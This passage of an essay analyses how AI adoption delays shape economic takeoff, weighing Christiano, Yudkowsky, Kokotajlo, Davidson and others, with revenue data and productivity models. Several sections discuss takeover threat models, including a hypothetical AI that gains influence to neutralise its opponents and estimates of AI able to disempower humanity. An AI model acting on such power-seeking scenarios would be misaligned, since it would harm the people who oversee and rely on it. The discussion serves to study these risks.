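Current AI seems to be well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that put the equivalent score for teams of AI agents between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the number of agents raises output by only 40 to 60 percent. These estimates probably understate the value of large teams because they ignore how much sooner large teams finish. Imas and colleagues also cite a remark by OpenAI researcher Noam Brown that less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs came from coordination between agents.

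An improvement in coordination too small to show up on any benchmark could cause an economy close to a threshold to reorganise, while large gains in task skills could lead to little reorganisation in an economy far below it. Most benchmarks test one AI system at a time, so they are a poor guide to how close our economy is to a threshold.

### Do rivals speed each other up?

Competition could bring firms' decisions closer together in time. In the adoption model, a firm with a constant cost of 400 would redesign its work after four years. Suppose its rivals have already done so and are taking customers worth 15 a year in profit. Redesigning would now bring in a and also stop that loss, so the firm redesigns when a + 15 = 40, which happens after 2.5 years.

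But competition can also slow adoption. If rivals use AI to cut their prices, a late adopter earns less from each extra unit it produces. If this halved the firm's gain, the firm would wait eight years, until a reached 80. Which effect is stronger depends on how much a firm loses by not adopting AI compared with how much lower prices reduce its gain from adopting.

A surge is more plausible when firms can't benefit from their own changes until other firms change too. The insurer's new claims procedure was useless until hospitals sent their bills electronically. If dozens of insurers had prepared similar procedures, they could all start benefiting in the year the hospitals switched.

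Online freelancing may be an early example of rapid replacement. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which freelancers' jobs and earnings fell after generative AI arrived, while the remaining work became more complex. Freelancers mostly work alone, so a customer can replace one with AI without reorganising a company. This fits the idea that AI can displace separate producers quickly, but it also makes freelancing a poor guide to large firms.

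Official statistics could make a real surge look larger than it was, because they overstate TFP growth late in a J-curve.

### What would spread the effect out?

In the simplest version of the model, all firms redesign their work on the same day, at a cost of 250 each. Together they would need resources worth a quarter of the economy's yearly output at once. No economy could supply them, partly because people who can redesign a workflow are scarce.

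A shortage of skilled installers can spread a sudden jump over ten years, even when all firms have identical costs. Suppose installers can redesign only a tenth of all firms each year. Identical firms would still all want to start after 2.5 years, but the last would finish after 12.5 years. In year 5, only a quarter would have redesigned, and the average gain would be 12.5 instead of 50. Installers could also raise their prices, which would persuade firms with less to gain to wait.

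Equipment can be a bottleneck too, as lathes and power lines were for factory electrification. AI needs chips, data centres and electricity, whose suppliers need time to expand.

Cheaper redesign would ease these shortages. When costs halve every year in the model, firms pay an average of about 44 each, or roughly 2 percent of the economy's output a year during the surge, which a large economy could probably manage. Falling costs therefore help produce a surge both by leading firms to plan their redesigns for about the same time and by making it possible to carry them out.

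Differences between firms make adoption more gradual, and the model includes only one of them. If some firms also gain four times as much from AI as others (*a* rises by 5 per year at some and 20 at others), the adoption period with halving costs grows from about 2.2 years to 3.5, which is still fairly short. Differences in how quickly costs fall matter more. If redesign stays expensive for half of all firms, perhaps because regulators must approve each change or the software is decades old, those firms stay on the slow timetable and finish only after ten years.

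We have seen large differences between new and old codebases at one software company, and between young and old manufacturers. Redesign is unlikely to become worthwhile at the same time for firms this different, even if they all use the same AI.

Thresholds inside firms also tend to average out. One company might switch to longer chains when AI's reliability reaches 0.77, another at 0.85 and a third at 0.95. Each switch is abrupt, but the total across thousands of companies could rise smoothly. Demirer and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, rigid production methods at individual firms add up to a smooth relationship between labour and output for the whole economy.

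Whole sectors can start at different times as well. Imagine an economy with five sectors of equal size, each of which raises its output by 10 percent over two years. If they all start together, annual national growth is about 5 percentage points higher for two years. If they start two years apart, it is only about 1 point higher, but for ten years. The total gain is about the same, but it is much more noticeable when the sectors start together. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's later model, each new group of adopters also goes through its own slow phase, which can cancel part of the previous group's gains.

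Where displaced workers go also affects national growth. The economist Daron Acemoglu, as summarised in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, expects workers to move from tasks that AI makes easy to harder ones in healthcare, education and skilled trades. If AI contributes little there, economy-wide productivity barely rises, even as call centres become far more efficient. The early spread of personal computers followed this pattern. AI would avoid it only if it also became good at the harder work.

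### Jump or ramp?

The same steady progress in AI could produce either result, depending on the conditions firms face:

| | Favours a jump | Favours a ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of redesign | High at first, then falls quickly for nearly everyone | Stays constant, or falls much faster for some firms than others |
| Early redesigns | Work only with the AI of their day, so firms wait | Keep working as AI improves, so firms can start early |
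| Human steps | AI takes over the last ones in many jobs at about the same time | Some steps stay human for a long time |
| Other firms | Firms lose heavily by standing still, or need partners to switch first | Firms can gain alone, or lower prices reduce the reward for catching up |
| Installers and equipment | Supply grows as fast as demand | Firms have to queue |
| Sectors | Reach the point where AI pays together | Start years apart |

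National output would jump only if several of these conditions held at once. High redesign costs make firms wait, but a surge follows only if those costs then fall for most firms together and there are enough people and equipment to do the work. A shortage of installers or a few years' difference between sectors can be enough to make the rise gradual. Sudden change is therefore more likely in a single company or industry than in the whole economy. For steady AI progress to cause a national surge, something would have to lower the cost of redesign in banks, hospitals and factories within the same few years and also do much of the installation work.

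## Does delayed payoff undermine the case for a gradual AI transition?

Delay undermines the prediction that AI will visibly speed up the world economy some years before it becomes extremely powerful, which is one part of the case. That prediction can fail if firms take too long to reorganise around partial AI. The claim that AI's abilities will improve without sudden jumps does not depend on how fast firms reorganise. AI companies' revenue also shows that customers will pay a lot for partial AI while its effect on GDP is still small.

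### From useful AI to a faster economy

AI researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that takeoff would be gradual. His proposed test was whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

Even this gradual version would be extraordinary. For world output to double in four years, it must grow about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, roughly the recent rate, doubling takes 23 years. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that the usual name, "slow takeoff", is misleading. The term describes a smooth change, which could still come soon and finish quickly. The research group AI Impacts looked for past doublings of world output that broke an equivalent rule, and pointed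 to a period between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC.

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first. Because developers try to make AI useful, the slightly worse version should be almost as useful. It might raise growth to 50 percent a year, some years before better AI raises it to 100 percent. Extremely powerful AI would then arrive in "a world where crazy stuff is already happening", and people would have had time to notice.

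The weak point is the assumption that useful AI will raise output. Electric motors were useful to the factories that bought them in the 1910s, but total factor productivity in US manufacturing barely grew that decade.

Christiano considered this problem. He wrote that current AI is slow to deploy and powerful AI will be fast, so AI in between should take an intermediate length of time. But that could still be too long for its gains to appear before powerful AI arrives. Suppose partial AI doubles the output of every firm that reorganises around it, but most firms are still reorganising four years later, when someone builds AI that can double world output in a year without waiting for them.

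If a quarter of firms reorganise each year, world output has doubled by the time the powerful AI arrives, and Christiano's prediction holds. If only a tenth reorganise each year and AI's abilities are the same, partial AI has raised output by 40 percent. Ordinary growth of 3 percent a year brings the total increase to about 58 percent, so his prediction fails.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, commented on the essay section by section in September 2021. He and Christiano published the chat log, which includes their argument afterwards. Yudkowsky called the inference that slightly worse AI would produce almost as much growth "a massively invalid reasoning step".

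Part of his objection is about regulation and bureaucracy. He pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait was for permission to sell it, so AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. Governments that wanted to double GDP could already open their borders and let people build more houses, and he expected them to obstruct house-building AI in the same way. He therefore predicted that world GDP would stay on trend until AI was powerful enough to get around such barriers, by which time it would be too late to do anything.

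He also doubted that AI's effects would grow smoothly with its abilities. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the "brain tech" of humans but nowhere near 10 percent of our effect on the world. AI might cross a similar threshold when it can improve itself. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average and grows without limit if it produces 1.001.

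The history of electricity and computers supports Yudkowsky's view that useful technology can take a long time to raise output. It doesn't show whether AI has a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and people. He may be wrong that regulation is the main barrier, since most of the delays in factories and offices came from prices, old equipment and the difficulty of reorganising, and regulators played little part. If so, his prediction about GDP would apply more widely, because those obstacles also exist in lightly regulated industries.

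Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers work hard to make each AI system useful. On regulation, he listed things AI could still improve, including factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and power lines, and thought it unlikely that every country would refuse. He also asked why, if useless prototypes can suddenly become world-changing, we don't see more technologies jump from no value to enormous value.

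But Christiano conceded that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing. He was talking only about AI research, but the same could happen in the rest of the economy if firms leave capable AI unused for years and then adopt it at about the same time.

### A small part of a large economy

The essay *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on barriers to adoption. It divides the economy into the part that AI drives and everything else. AI's part can grow quickly for years while still too small to notice, then overtake the rest soon after it becomes visible.

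Christiano replied with an example in which AI can fully replace people, so total output is AI's output plus people's, and people always produce 100. If AI's output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100 to 300, which raises the total from 200 to 400. Four years before AI reached 100, it produced only about 1, so the total rose from about 101 to 200 over those four years. A little ordinary growth would make that a full doubling, so Christiano's prediction narrowly holds.

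Suppose AI's output quadruples every year while the rest of the economy produces a constant 100. Total output first doubles within a year when AI's output grows from 50 to 200, which raises the total from 150 to 300. Over the previous four years, the total rose only from about 100 to 150. The prediction that output will double over four years before it first doubles in one year therefore fails, even though AI's output grew at a constant rate.

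Growth of about threefold a year is therefore the dividing line. Christiano put the chance of a one-year doubling coming first at 30 percent in his original post. In his reply to the essay, he raised it to 40 to 50 percent, mostly for cases close to the line.

He gave several reasons why AI's output might grow more slowly than this. For example, people and AI can produce more together than separately, which makes early AI more valuable, and new computers take time to build. But slow adoption weakens his argument, because if firms make little use of partial AI but a lot of use of its successor, AI's output could grow well over threefold a year just when it starts to matter.

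### Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom"

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) gives a reason to expect this pattern. He thought developers would turn chatbots into a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that joins a company, reads its documents, messages colleagues and completes projects lasting weeks. He expected this agent to be far easier to integrate than intermediate models, which need a lot of tedious work to change workflows and build the infrastructure around them.

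Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that integrating the intermediate models would take longer than building the remote worker. In that case, firms would still not have got the full value out of those models when the remote worker arrived, so the economic value of AI would jump. He called this a "sonic boom". He wrote that the jump "could be somewhat discontinuous", but did not estimate its size.

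Companies have been slow to integrate partial AI, but it is much less certain that its successors will be easy to integrate. Aschenbrenner himself compares current AI to a clever employee who arrived five minutes ago and knows nothing about the company. An AI claims clerk, for example, would still have to learn which hospitals send confusing bills. The agents that firms have tried so far have often left employees with more work to check.

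His argument also requires intermediate models to leave a lot of value unclaimed. They could do that while still earning large sums, so high AI revenue wouldn't refute the argument, but it would limit how much of AI's value can come from the final jump.

### Could the danger come before the growth?

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, objected to using GDP at all. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argued that the important moment is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI's abilities would cause both this loss and faster growth, but the two could require different abilities or arrive after different delays.

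Speeding up the world economy takes time, because companies have to design and test new products and build factories to make them. AI also has to become cheaper than the workers it replaces. But gaining political power might require only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Rival governments might also keep their best AI off the market.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still roughly on its old trend. Growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. He admits that the analogy is far from perfect, but it does show that a large shift in power can come long before any change in world growth.

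In one of his scenarios, companies take years to deploy each new AI technology. Everyone can see AI improving, and weaker systems are very profitable. But by the time those systems have spread widely enough to raise growth, much more powerful ones exist, and world economic growth goes from 3 percent a year to 300 percent, with no sustained period at 30 percent in between.

GDP can also mislead in the opposite direction. In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government project suddenly produces human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The AI soon gains enough influence to neutralise its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. World output then doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the transition counts as gradual under Christiano's test, even though the dangerous system appeared with little warning.

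Matthew Barnett wrote in a comment on Kokotajlo's post that output may fall at first while firms reorganise, as it does in the sowing phase of Helpman and Trajtenberg's model.

Kokotajlo's point about GDP doesn't depend on the separately disputed assumption that AI will seek power, though many of his scenarios do. If useful AI takes many years to affect output, GDP mainly reflects the AI of several years ago.

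### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, distinguishes capability takeoff from impact takeoff, which people often confuse. Capability takeoff is how fast AI's abilities rise around human level, and impact takeoff is how fast its effects on the world rise.

Davidson measures capability takeoff by the time between AI that could "readily" automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could readily automate all of them. In his full report for Open Philanthropy, "readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary workflow changes and could finish them within a year if they made it a priority. The measure doesn't depend on whether any organisation actually automates the tasks.

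Davidson estimates that AI at the 20 percent mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. World output is about $100 trillion a year, about half of which goes to workers, and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion.

His best guess was that capability takeoff would last about three years. But if AI did what people wanted, he expected it to take about ten years to go from performing 20 percent of tasks in practice to more than 95 percent. New technologies usually spread slowly, workers and organisations resist being replaced, and people would be cautious about letting AI make important decisions.

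On those numbers, AI's impact would grow more gradually than its abilities. Davidson also describes how the impact could be more abrupt. Developers might keep their best AI for their own research for as long as that speeds up their progress, then all rush to deploy it. Very capable AI might also help its users get past regulatory barriers quickly.

AI's abilities can rise steadily while their impact doesn't. In a hypothetical example, AI becomes able to do another 20 percent of tasks every year. If each new ability takes six years to come into wide use, the impact also rises steadily. If the delay instead shrinks by a year with each new ability, because better AI is easier to adopt, all the abilities come into wide use at the same time.

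| Share of tasks AI can do | Year AI reaches it | Year of wide use, delay always six years | Year of wide use, delay shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 40% | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 60% | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 80% | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 100% | 4 | 10 | 6 |

If the delay is constant, impact is as gradual as ability but comes six years later. If the delay shrinks, five years of progress reach the economy in a single year. A long delay therefore undermines Christiano's forecast about output only if it also gets shorter as AI improves.

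Even a constant delay would remove the warning, though, because in both cases AI can do every task by year 4 and the economy shows no effect until year 6.

Davidson's definition of "readily" treats part of the delay in adopting AI as a limit on its capability. A task that requires three years of reorganisation doesn't count as one that AI can readily automate, however well the AI performs it. If better AI suddenly cut the reorganisation to less than a year, his measure of capability would jump even if the AI's skill at the task had improved smoothly.

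Davidson expects AI research to be an exception, with impact following capability closely, because developers already understand the technology, face fewer regulatory obstacles, and have strong reasons to use AI on their own work. He estimated a chance of about 15 percent that AI able to disempower humanity would arrive while AI was still adding less than $3 trillion a year, or about 3 percent of world output, to the economy outside AI research. Although he called this number especially unreliable, it implies a modest but serious chance of reaching that point with little economic warning.

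### What revenue and investment can show

Useful AI can show up in other figures long before it shows up in GDP. In 2021, Christiano told Yudkowsky that he expected AI's value to rise gradually in many industries, along with investment and the valuations of AI companies. In his reply to the essay, he said AI revenue was probably the biggest question. He thought a gradual takeoff, by his measure, was very likely if revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI transformed the world. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, he thought the answer would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investment in AI.

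By late 2026, revenue was in the lower of those ranges but growing fast. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45 percent more than in the second (Wheatley, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, 2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion, nearly 50 percent more than in the second quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026).

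Companies also report annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), and OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Together they come to about $131 billion a year, or a little over 0.1 percent of world output.

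These sales support Christiano's view that partial AI would be valuable well before AI could do everything, but they don't refute Yudkowsky. In 2021 he said he could imagine much better coding assistants and a hundred-billion-dollar AI companion industry within ten years. He thought his view ruled out AI with trillions in revenue and investment across the economy. Revenue would have to grow roughly tenfold before it started to distinguish their predictions.

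Revenue figures are also less precise than they look. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported at the end of September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. A later report put it at $50 billion, unchanged from two months earlier, so two reports from about the same time differed by nearly $20 billion. OpenAI's quarterly performance was also nearly 20 percent below its own projections. Anthropic warned in its filing that its growth might slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

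Even an exact figure for AI sales would not measure how much AI adds to output. Yudkowsky noted that competition could keep AI companies' earnings far below the value their customers get. Sales can also exceed that value, since a company may pay for AI that nobody there uses well. Sales show that customers think AI is worth its price, but most executives surveyed in 2026 had not seen it affect productivity.

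Investment depends even more on expectations. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of the cost by the end of 2030. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion when it listed its shares. Together, those valuations are about 20 times the companies' combined annualised revenue.

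Christiano had estimated the total value investors placed on advanced AI at in the low hundreds of billions, so valuations have moved in the direction he expected. But Yudkowsky pointed out that Tesla and Bitcoin also soared in value without much effect on housing or steel production. High valuations show that investors expect AI to matter a great deal, but such expectations can be wrong, as they were for many technology companies in 1999.

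### How much warning would remain?

Christiano can give up his forecast about output and still maintain that AI's abilities will improve continuously, because slow adoption isn't evidence against that claim. But the forecast was reassuring because it implied that people would see the economy changing before the most dangerous systems arrived. Without it, they need to watch something other than GDP for early warning.

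The next table estimates how long AI would take to noticeably affect GDP, even if its output grew smoothly. It uses Christiano's simple sum, starting from $131 billion in AI revenue, which is treated as output. AI's output is assumed to triple every year while the rest of world output stays at $100 trillion. The table is not a forecast.

| Year | AI's output | AI's contribution to world growth |
|---|---|---|
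| 1 | $0.4 trillion | 0.3 points |
| 2 | $1.2 trillion | 0.8 points |
| 3 | $3.5 trillion | 2.3 points |
| 4 | $10.6 trillion | 7 points |
| 5 | $32 trillion | 19 points |
| 6 | $96 trillion | 48 points |
| 7 | $287 trillion | 98 points |

For the first two years, the effect on world growth would be easy to mistake for an ordinary good year. It would become hard to miss in year 3 or 4, which leaves three or four years of warning before output almost doubles in a single year. Statisticians need time to publish and revise their figures, and uncounted investment could hide some of the gain. If firms held off adopting AI and then caught up together, the warning could be much shorter.

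In 2021, Christiano suggested betting on whether the world economy would grow 10 percent in some year before a catastrophe. He thought such growth was very likely but acknowledged that it might come too late to help. In the table, growth reaches about 10 percent in year 4, once we add 3 percentage points of ordinary growth.

Revenue gives an earlier signal, because a company can start paying for AI before it has reorganised. But it doesn't count AI that developers keep for their own research. A developer that moved its chips from serving customers to research could have flat sales even as its most capable systems improved faster than ever.

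Tests of AI capabilities do not require customers, so they can give the earliest evidence of progress. They are less useful for judging AI's economic effects, because a system can pass a test long before firms can rely on it.

Kokotajlo suggested watching the conditions that determine whether people could respond. These include whether smaller AI failures happen before a catastrophic one, whether capable systems differ from one another or all derive from the same model, whether a few projects are far ahead of the rest, how worried people are about AI, and how much else is changing at the same time. These are harder to measure than GDP, but he preferred to make relevant measures more precise rather than rely on GDP, which might move too late.

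The share of AI research that AI does may be the most informative signal, because adoption is probably fastest there and can speed up everything that follows. It is also one of the hardest to see from outside, because GDP statistics are public but mostly the developers know how much of their research AI does. Everyone else depends on what they disclose.

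## Will AI shorten the delay that earlier technologies had?

AI will probably pay off sooner than electricity or computers did, but mostly in office work that firms can reorganise without waiting for anyone else. Part of the earlier delay came from waiting for cheap, suitable equipment, and most offices already have what they need to use AI. AI may also do some of the reorganising itself, but it does much less to speed up regulators, clinical trials or building work. Even AI laboratories, which face few of these obstacles, report speed-ups that vary widely.

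### Why the delay could be shorter

An office worker can use AI in a web browser, whereas a factory owner in 1900 often had to build a generating plant before running the first electric motor. The expensive equipment for AI sits in data centres and serves many customers at once, who can move to a better model without replacing anything in the office. Data centres still take time to build, so a surge in demand could bring back some of the earlier delay.

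AI agents could also shorten the slowest part of installing a new system. Hardware and software made up only about a fifth of the cost of the enterprise systems described earlier. Agents that halved the other costs would have saved about 40 percent of the total, far more than free software would have.

New kinds of intangible capital usually take many years to build. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, also suggest that this could go faster if AI agents build up their own knowledge of how to work together. They offer this as a question for research, without evidence that agents can do it yet. Until they can, people have to design the new processes.

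Knowledge may also spread faster between machines than between people. Older software could follow only rules that someone could state. AI models learn from examples, and their owners can copy what they have learned. An insurer could open its tenth claims office with a copy of the agent that works in the first. A rival insurer would have to develop its own agent unless the first one shared it, so copying shortens the delay within firms more than across the economy.

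A firm would need less redesign to use an agent that works like an employee, such as Aschenbrenner's remote worker, because the agent could take over an existing job. But a firm that leaves its routine alone may gain less, as in the ten-hour job described earlier. It would get most of the benefit of a redesign without doing one only if the agent could review the work and hand it over as well as draft it.

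New firms have an advantage over established ones because they have no old routines to redesign, but they start small. If AI-based startups had 2 percent of an industry's sales and grew 50 percent a year while the industry stayed the same size, they would need about eight years to reach half of sales.

### What if AI makes coordination cheaper?

Reorganising is slow partly because people in different departments have to change together. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models a firm in which AI makes it cheaper to coordinate people. The model treats this AI as a separate input, which Farach calls agent capital:

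coordination cost per worker = c₀ / (1 + γ × K)

Here K is the amount of agent capital, γ (gamma) is how well it reduces the cost, and c₀ is the cost without it. The maximum number of people a manager can coordinate is 1 divided by the cost.

Farach's example is a newsroom. With a cost of 0.3, one editor can manage 3.3 reporters. If K is 5 and γ is 1, the cost falls to 0.05 and the editor can manage 20. By the same formulas, a newsroom with 400 reporters would go from five layers of editors to two, and from about 171 editors to 21.

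The effect on output depends on what the firm does with the spare capacity. If an editor keeps the same 3.3 reporters, the team's output rises 42 percent because the reporters lose less time to coordination. If the editor takes on the full 20, the team produces 3.2 times as much with 4.8 times as many people, so output per person falls by about a third. Farach's simulation starts with only about 67 of 400 workers employed, and AI raises output there largely by creating jobs for the others, which could not happen in an economy near full employment.

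The benefits may also be uneven. Farach considers a manager with a tenth of the best manager's skill. This manager gets 63 percent as much effective agent capital as the best one if the AI is easy for everyone to use, but only 0.1 percent as much if it mainly helps people who are already good at coordinating. In the second case, most firms, which have ordinary managers, might gain little until the AI became easier to use.

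The model compares firms with more and less agent capital. It leaves out the cost and time of moving from one structure to another, so it can't be used to estimate how long a reorganisation takes. Cheaper coordination might help departments change together, but it would also make most of the newsroom's editors redundant, and managers like them usually plan reorganisations.

Some evidence suggests that companies are moving in the direction Farach predicts. He cites a 2025 study by Ewens and Giroud, which found that US listed companies cut layers of management after adopting AI. He also cites a study suggesting that the opposite can happen, because workers who rely on AI may lose skills and need closer supervision.

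### The case for decades of delay

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known argument for a long delay. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. New methods can appear every few months, but adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

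Safety is a large part of their argument. One of their examples is a tool from the health-records company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. After that, a hospital has good reason to test the next tool thoroughly, even if its developer reports excellent results.

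Liability also delays adoption. A hospital that replaces one of its two radiologists with AI is still liable for a missed tumour, so it will want strong evidence first. The Swedish breast-screening trial provided some, but it needed more than 100,000 women, and faster software doesn't shorten the time it takes to recruit patients and follow their health.

Suppose a hospital needs a year to connect a new AI system and write procedures for it, then two years for trials and approval. If agents cut the first year's work to one month, the wait falls from 36 months to 25. Further improvements in the agents could save at most one more month.

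Even people who expect very powerful AI accept that such limits exist. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines "a datacenter full of geniuses", but says that limits such as the speed of the outside world, missing data, human constraints and the laws of physics would hold it back. People disagree mostly about how much of the economy these limits affect.

Physical work could limit how much AI shortens the delay. For example, an architect who uses AI to finish a design in a day still has to wait for the builders. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 38 percent of US workers have jobs outside management, professional, sales and office work. By a measure based on how people use Anthropic's Claude, AI covers about 22 percent of the work in office and professional jobs but only 1 percent in the others.

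The time it takes to check AI's work could also determine how long the delay lasts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI what to do and overseeing it. This weakens one of the arguments for a short delay, that customers can switch to a better model without extra work, because they may have to test the new model first. A bank that spent six months checking how one model judges loan applications can't assume that the next model will make the same decisions.

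Their argument is strongest for high-stakes work. The sepsis tool is weak evidence about advertising or software prototypes, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to fix. Past technologies are also an imperfect guide to AI, since some of their delay came from equipment shortages that offices no longer face. The delay is therefore likely to vary widely between industries, which would make a sudden surge in productivity across the economy less likely.

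### Are AI laboratories already faster?

As Davidson argued, AI laboratories should be able to adopt AI faster than almost any other organisation. Their work is also already done on computers. If AI didn't speed up that work, there would be little reason to expect quick gains elsewhere.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), when staff gave the company's agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 percent without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

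An agent that succeeds 46 percent of the time saves less than 46 percent of the work time, because someone has to check every result. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, checking the agent's result takes one hour, and a person redoes every failure from scratch. The average task then takes 2.6 hours, a saving of 13 percent. At March's success rate it would take 3.3 hours, which is longer than doing it by hand. At 79 percent it would take 1.6 hours. Steady improvement can therefore turn a loss of time into a large saving, but the outcome depends heavily on how long checking takes.

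Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. They estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they attribute perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

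Both numbers are uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times, and its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that the researchers ruled out one obvious alternative explanation, that Anthropic was increasing its computing power faster.

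Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed its latest model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. But a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

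The three reports conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. OpenAI counted completed tasks, while METR and Google DeepMind looked at how quickly models were improving. Agents can finish more tasks without speeding up research if the laboratory is short of chips for experiments or people to decide which experiments to run. Still, Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear to have had different results from similar technology. Better tools, different bottlenecks or different ways of measuring progress could explain the gap, but there is too little public evidence to tell which.

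These results are a poor guide to how quickly a hospital or an insurer will benefit. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers that are easy to check. OpenAI's median researcher also used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. That may make sense for a laboratory that runs its own models, but few firms could spend that much on each employee.

Faster progress at AI laboratories could widen the gap between what AI can do and what the economy gets from it. Suppose other firms always take four years to put a new AI system to full use. If the laboratories double their speed, the systems those firms are fully using will trail the newest ones by eight years of progress at the old rate, instead of four.

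### How adoption changes the forecasts

Korinek and colleagues, in their paper for the Anthropic Institute, calculate what three different paths for AI would do to the US economy by 2030. They do not say how likely each path is. In their model, AI's effect on TFP is roughly:

TFP gain = 0.6 × share of tasks AI affects × share of that work done with AI × gain per use

The 0.6 is workers' share of income. The gain per use is in logarithms, so 0.45 means a task becomes about 57 percent more productive. The table gives the main assumptions and results for the start of 2030.

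| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly GDP growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Korinek and colleagues assume an adoption lag in their model rather than deriving it from firms' decisions. They assume that in mid-2026 AI does 10 percent of the work it could affect, and they choose how far that share rises by 2030. In the substantial scenario, the middle one, it reaches 40 percent in three and a half years. Electricity's share of factory power took about ten years to rise by a similar amount. The comparison is loose, but the delay is much shorter even in this middle scenario. Korinek and colleagues note that language models have recently spread faster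 still.

To separate AI's abilities from its adoption, the next table applies their rough formula to every combination of the two. Each figure is the total TFP gain by 2030.

| AI's abilities | 20% adoption | 40% adoption | 60% adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Substantial | 1.6% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Extreme | 4.8% | 9.6% | 14.4% |

AI with extreme capabilities and slow adoption raises total factor productivity by about as much as AI with substantial capabilities and fast adoption. Weak productivity growth in 2030 would therefore be poor evidence that AI's capabilities had stalled.

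A short delay in adoption would greatly reduce the TFP gain by 2030. If adoption in the extreme scenario stayed at 10 percent until mid-2028 and then followed the same curve, it would reach only 25 percent by the start of 2030, and the TFP gain would be about 6 percent instead of 14. If AI's abilities kept improving on the same path, TFP would catch up in the early 2030s, rising faster than in the original scenario because each new use would be worth more.

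Growth also speeds up sharply in the original scenario, even though nothing in it changes suddenly. Between mid-2026 and 2030, the share of tasks AI affects rises 3.6-fold, adoption rises sixfold and the gain per use (in logarithms) rises 1.8-fold. Together, these increases multiply AI's effect on TFP by about 38. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, this scenario would probably require both self-improving AI and rapid adoption. Some of the economists who reviewed the work thought the scenario was better treated as a thought experiment.

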